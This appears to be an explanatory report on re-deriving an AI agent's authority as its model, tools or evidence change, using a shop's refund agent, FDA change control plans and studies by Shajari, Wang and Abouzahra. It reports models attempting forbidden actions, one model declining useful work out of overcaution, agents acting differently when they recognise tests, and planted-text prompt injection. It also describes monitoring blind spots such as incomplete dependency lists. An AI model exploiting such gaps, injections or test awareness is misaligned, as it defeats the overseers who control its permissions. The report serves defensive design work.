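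Frequent updates also make it harder to know how far to trust the argument. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) points out that somebody has to decide how confident to be in each new version. The paper proposes a method for stating belief in a claim in words, such as "very high", and making that belief depend on an indicator. For example, the shop could record very high belief in G3 while staff find fewer than three wrong refunds a week, and low belief otherwise.

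Crossing one of these thresholds starts a review, but the agent keeps its permission until the review ends.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid a full review after every change to a medical device by accepting a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP). Without one, a company that wants to make certain changes normally has to ask the agency again, which is slow for software whose model improves every few months. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these plans, according to *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

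The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance for devices that use AI. A plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and what their effects will be. The testing part includes acceptance criteria set in advance, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA must approve the plan along with the device before the company makes any change under it (RAPS, 2024). The company can then make those changes without a new submission, but it must follow the plan exactly, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Any other change that would normally need a submission still needs one.

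The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent, covering new versions of the same supplier's model used with the same tools and instructions. Before switching, engineers would replay 3,000 tickets and plant text in 300 others. The new version would pass if it made no more than 20 wrong refunds and did not pay out on any of the planted texts. An agent that got 1% of its refunds wrong would have less than a 5% chance of passing the replay test. The finance director would sign the plan once, and engineers could then install any version that passed.

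This suits model updates that the shop controls. It doesn't help with the notes a learning agent writes for itself, or with a courier strike, because nobody plans those changes or chooses when they happen. The precedent also shows only that a regulator is willing to approve changes this way, not that devices updated under a plan stay safe.

### From a change to a smaller permission

Shajari's proposal, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, also covers unplanned changes. It recalculates an agent's authority from whatever evidence still holds:

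1. Something changes, such as the model, a tool or the market. The system consults a map of dependencies to find the evidence that the change might affect.
2. It checks whether each of those items is still valid and applicable. A test report on the old model may be genuine and unexpired, and therefore valid, but it doesn't apply to the new model.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports. A claim that loses one test may survive because of another.
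4. It applies the organisation's policy, which specifies how much authority each set of surviving claims justifies. The result can't exceed the authority ceiling.
5. If the agent's authority has changed, the system raises a version number by one.

Shajari writes the evidence that counts at time *t* as

E*ₜ = { e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ) }

where Eₜ is all the available evidence and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The agent's authority is then

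A_eff = F(A, Xₜ, E*ₜ, Cₜ, P), with A_eff ≼ A

where A is the ceiling, Cₜ the surviving claims and P the policy. The symbol ≼ means "no more permissive in any respect", so a higher spending limit can't be offset by a stricter approval rule if the limit itself is above the ceiling.

A change often leaves an agent's authority as it was, because it may affect no evidence, or affect some evidence while the claim it supports still holds. Authority can also change while the evidence stays the same, as when a manager tightens the policy. New evidence can restore lost authority, but an agent can't raise its own authority by learning a new skill or vouching for itself.

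### Rejecting actions approved under older authority

Reducing an agent's authority doesn't stop the actions it has already queued. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. If the program that processes the queue treats every item as approved, it will carry out an order that the current evidence no longer justifies.

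Each approved order therefore carries the version number under which it was approved. The enforcement point compares that number with the current one and rejects the order because 41 does not match 42. The agent may resubmit the order, and the system will evaluate it under version 42. Nobody edited the trading policy in this example, so a system that cancelled approvals only after policy edits would have let the order through.

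An agent's authority may shrink just after the enforcement point checks the version number and sends an order to an outside broker. The broker doesn't check version numbers, so it will still carry out the order. To close this gap completely, the broker would have to compare the numbers itself as part of accepting the order.

An approval can also end while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, the compliance team may clear an agent with a $10,000 limit to place one $8,000 order, then withdraw that clearance. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but has not built it.

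### What Shajari's tests showed

Shajari added the method to an open-source trading program and tested six scenarios with a simulated broker.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a kind of trade that nobody has authorized, and an authorized kind for an asset outside its scope | The system refused both |
| A less-tested model replaces the tested one | The agent's authority shrank |
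| The market enters conditions that the evidence doesn't cover, then returns to normal | The largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, then the agent regained its authority |
| Two organisations with different policies lose the same evidence | The cautious one allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading; the other allowed $5,000 and live trading |
| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
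| The agent submits an order approved under version 1 after the version has become 2 | The gateway rejected it before contacting the broker |

These results show that the mechanism works as designed in one trading program. They are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere, since Shajari devised the method, wrote the tests, and has applied for patents in this area. The tests also supplied each change to the system directly, so they didn't measure whether it could detect one. In the last scenario the old order went straight to the gateway, so the queue remains untested. Shajari has not compared the method with a well-built alternative, such as permissions that expire after a few minutes.

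The most serious limit is that nothing proves that the list of dependencies is complete. The system ignored the dashboard theme because no evidence on the list depended on it, and it would also ignore a real hazard that somebody had left off the list.

### Rechecking only the affected evidence

Matoi, the system that Wang published in October 2026, addresses the narrower problem of when a system can reuse its earlier analysis of what an action will do. In Wang's refund workflow, Matoi can reuse the analysis after a change to the dashboard theme, but needs a new one if the refund amount changes. If someone redirects the workflow's notification to an address outside the permitted list, Matoi repeats the analysis and refuses the notification. It checks the current limits, any revocations and the remaining budget every time, even when it reuses the analysis.

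The measured savings were small. When Wang compared reuse with rechecking every rule on the same inputs, reuse reduced total computation by 3.49% in the JavaScript version and 1.79% in the Python version. In each language, the results for five of the twelve groups of inputs were consistent with no saving. An earlier comparison found no net saving over an ordinary cache kept in protected storage.

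Wang also tried Matoi on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks for AI agents. Matoi could represent only five of 16 user plans and seven of nine attack plans. Within that subset, it allowed five legitimate transfers and refused all 35 combinations of an attack plan and a policy. Those combinations reuse the same few attacks, and the test ran scripts instead of live agents, so it checks the rules more than it measures security.

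Matoi also relies on a complete list of dependencies. Wang gives the example of a hidden setting that makes a workflow export customer data. If the setting isn't on the list, the harmful run looks identical to a harmless one. A separate check on exports could still block the export, but the claim to have analysed the whole workflow would be false.

The time needed to recalculate an agent's authority hardly matters for the shop. Shajari's prototype took about four millionths of a second, not counting the time to gather evidence. Rerunning the fraud tests and having staff approve refunds would take far longer. Selective rechecking is therefore most useful when it saves people from repeating tests that a change didn't affect, but neither study measured that saving.

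### Whether agents withdraw the right actions

An agent may learn in the middle of a task that one of its planned actions is no longer permitted. Suppose the refund agent plans to pay a refund, answer the customer and report a damaged parcel to the courier. If the shop then suspends its permission to pay refunds, the agent should drop the refund and carry on with the other two actions.

Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, tested this ability in 350 invented scenarios. Each one gives a language model a list of planned actions and what each depends on, then introduces events such as a revoked permission, new evidence or an order to stop. After each event, the model chooses for every action one of eight options, including proceed, ask permission, withdraw and resume. Some scenarios include traps, such as an action with a second source of support that remains valid, or a revocation that also cancels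 permissions the agent had passed on to others.

Abouzahra tested three small open models with three versions of the instructions across 3,150 runs. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had lost their support, and only one run was correct throughout. In the largest set of scenarios, 372 actions lost their support. With one version of the instructions, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 of them and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none.

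Qwen2.5-7B attempted a forbidden action in 31% to 50% of runs, compared with 78% to 95% for the other two models. Its rate was lower partly because it asked for checks or declined to act, so it also completed less useful work. An agent that stops all work after a change will look safe if nobody measures the work it should have continued.

Training helped but had side effects. After Abouzahra trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on similar scenarios, it withdrew 63% to 86% of the actions that had lost support. Another copy, trained on simpler scenarios, wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a source of support. Both copies also stopped reporting forged permissions, which the untrained model had usually reported.

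All three models are small and old by current standards, and the best models would very probably do better. But the scenarios were easier than real work in one respect, because the models could see exactly what each action depended on.

A simulated gate blocked every forbidden action, although the models attempted as many as before. The gate was guaranteed to succeed because it had access to the correct answers, but the result illustrates the right division of work. The shop should rely on the gateway to reject outdated refunds, and on the agent's own restraint only to avoid wasted requests.

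### Replacing the refund agent's model

Suppose the supplier retires the May 2026 model without notice and switches the refund agent to its successor. The supplier's software reports the new model's name, so the shop finds out immediately. The agent's tools, instructions and login stay the same. Here is what happens to the argument:

| Goal | What supports it | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the gateway blocks refunds over the limits | The gateway test | Still valid and applicable, because engineers tested the gateway and not the model |
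| | The assumption that the agent can't break into the gateway | In doubt, because the new model may be more capable |
| G3: at most 1% of refunds are wrong | The replay of 3,000 tickets | Valid, but no longer applicable |
| G4: planted text rarely obtains a refund | The planted-text test | Valid, but no longer applicable |
| G5: staff find and reverse wrong refunds within 30 days | Records of staff checks | Still valid and applicable, if staff read the customers' messages and not the agent's summaries |

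G3 and G4 lose their support, G5 keeps it, and G2 is in doubt until somebody examines the new model.

The shop's policy might suspend all refund requests from the agent while G2 is in doubt, and require staff to approve every refund while G3 or G4 lacks support. For the first few hours, the agent can therefore read complaints, look up orders and draft replies, but it can't send anything to the gateway. Engineers then confirm that its login can submit refund requests and do nothing else there. The new model could still find a flaw in the gateway's software, but the finance director may consider this check enough for refunds of this size. The agent can now propose refunds for staff to approve.

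Each of these steps changes the version number. If 12 approved refunds were waiting when the supplier switched models, the gateway rejects them, and staff decide on them later. If the shop never got confirmation of a payment, it should check whether the money went out before anyone tries again. Otherwise, the customer may be refunded twice.

A gateway cap low enough to keep losses within $120 a week, even if every refund were wrong, would be about $17 a day, which is too low to be useful. So until somebody tests the new model, staff approval has to replace the missing evidence. At three minutes each, approving 200 refunds a week takes ten hours and carries the usual risk of approval fatigue.

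Suppose the tests finish two days later. The new model gets 12 of 3,000 replayed tickets wrong, which is within the limit of 20, so G3 is supported again. But two of the 300 planted texts result in a refund. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 2.1%, so G4 remains unsupported.

The shop can still restore part of the permission. If the gateway receives a report of a lost parcel directly from the courier's system, text planted in a ticket can't change that report. The policy could allow refunds without staff approval in those cases and require approval for the rest until engineers have fixed the weakness.

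### False alarms and interrupted work

Lower thresholds catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. When the agent gets 0.5% of its refunds wrong, staff find about one wrong refund a week. If finding three in a week triggers an alarm, chance alone will cause about four alarms a year. Raising the threshold to five reduces that to about one every five years. But if the error rate rises to 2.5%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 88% with a threshold of three and only 56% with a threshold of five.

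People may also trigger alarms on purpose. Shajari warns of attacks that feed a system bad-looking evidence until it cuts the agent's authority. Someone trying to slow the shop's refunds could send 21 suspicious tickets a week. The shop could require a fraud analyst to confirm such an alarm before the agent loses its permission, but the agent should lose it immediately after a confirmed break-in at the gateway.

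Withdrawing one permission can interrupt unrelated work. Shajari's prototype has one version number for all of an agent's permissions, so if the shop stopped the agent from emailing customers, the gateway would also reject approved refunds that were still waiting. Separate numbers for separate permissions would avoid this, but Shajari has not built them. Permissions may also change halfway through a task and, as Wang notes, blocking a later step doesn't undo an earlier one. If the agent has paid a refund but can no longer tell the customer, she may complain again and ask for the same money.

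### Indicators that miss the hazard

Every indicator in the shop's table could look normal while the agent talked customers out of refunds they were owed, because the agent would issue fewer wrong refunds and staff would have fewer refunds to check. To catch this, the shop would need another measure, such as how many customers with valid claims never got their money.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Shajari acknowledges that evidence can then be genuine, current and apparently applicable but still fail to predict reliably how the agent behaves in use. The method has no check for this. It also misses changes that nobody observes, because the version number rises only after the system has registered a change and recalculated. If the supplier had altered the model without changing its name, the refund agent would have kept its full authority.

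Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect autonomous systems to change more in use than other systems do, and they want monitoring to cover both the system and its surroundings. This is sensible, but people still have to think of what to monitor. Someone at the shop should regularly check for complaints and losses that no indicator predicted.

### Pressure to restore permissions

While staff approve every refund, customers wait longer and the head of support has to explain why, so she has good reasons to want the agent's permission restored quickly. The easiest way to get it restored is to repeat a failed test until the agent passes.

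If the agent gives in to 1% of planted texts, a team that runs ten fresh tests of 300 texts each and reports only the best result has about a 40% chance of reporting a pass. The shop should therefore fix the pass mark in advance, as a change control plan does, and keep the result of every run. Before retesting after a failure, engineers should have to say what they changed.

Shajari suggests that it may be right to restore an agent's authority more slowly than it was removed, and in stages. The agent may ask for more authority, but independent sources, such as protected logs or human reviewers, should confirm the evidence. Success in a simulation may justify only small increases in authority in live use. The refund agent, for example, might go from needing staff approval to issuing refunds of up to $20 on its own, then $50, then $100.

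When recovery is slow, customers wait while a safe agent sits idle. If the shop makes recovery too difficult, its staff may avoid reporting problems that would suspend the agent. A spare agent on an already tested model, preferably from another supplier, would ease both problems.

### Choosing the ceiling

Shajari's method can reduce the refund agent's authority to nothing and restore it up to its $250 ceiling, but it never changes the ceiling. Shajari treats setting the ceiling as a separate decision for the people responsible.

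Test results can inform the decision without settling it. If the new model eventually passes every test and the head of support asks for a limit of $400, the results may show that the agent would make few mistakes with refunds of that size. The finance director would still have to decide how much the shop is willing to lose for faster refunds, and whether a person should look at any payment that large. The policy involves the same kind of choice. In Shajari's tests, two organisations lost the same evidence and set limits of $1,000 and $5,000. A request for $400 should therefore go to the finance director as a new decision, with its own record and safety argument.
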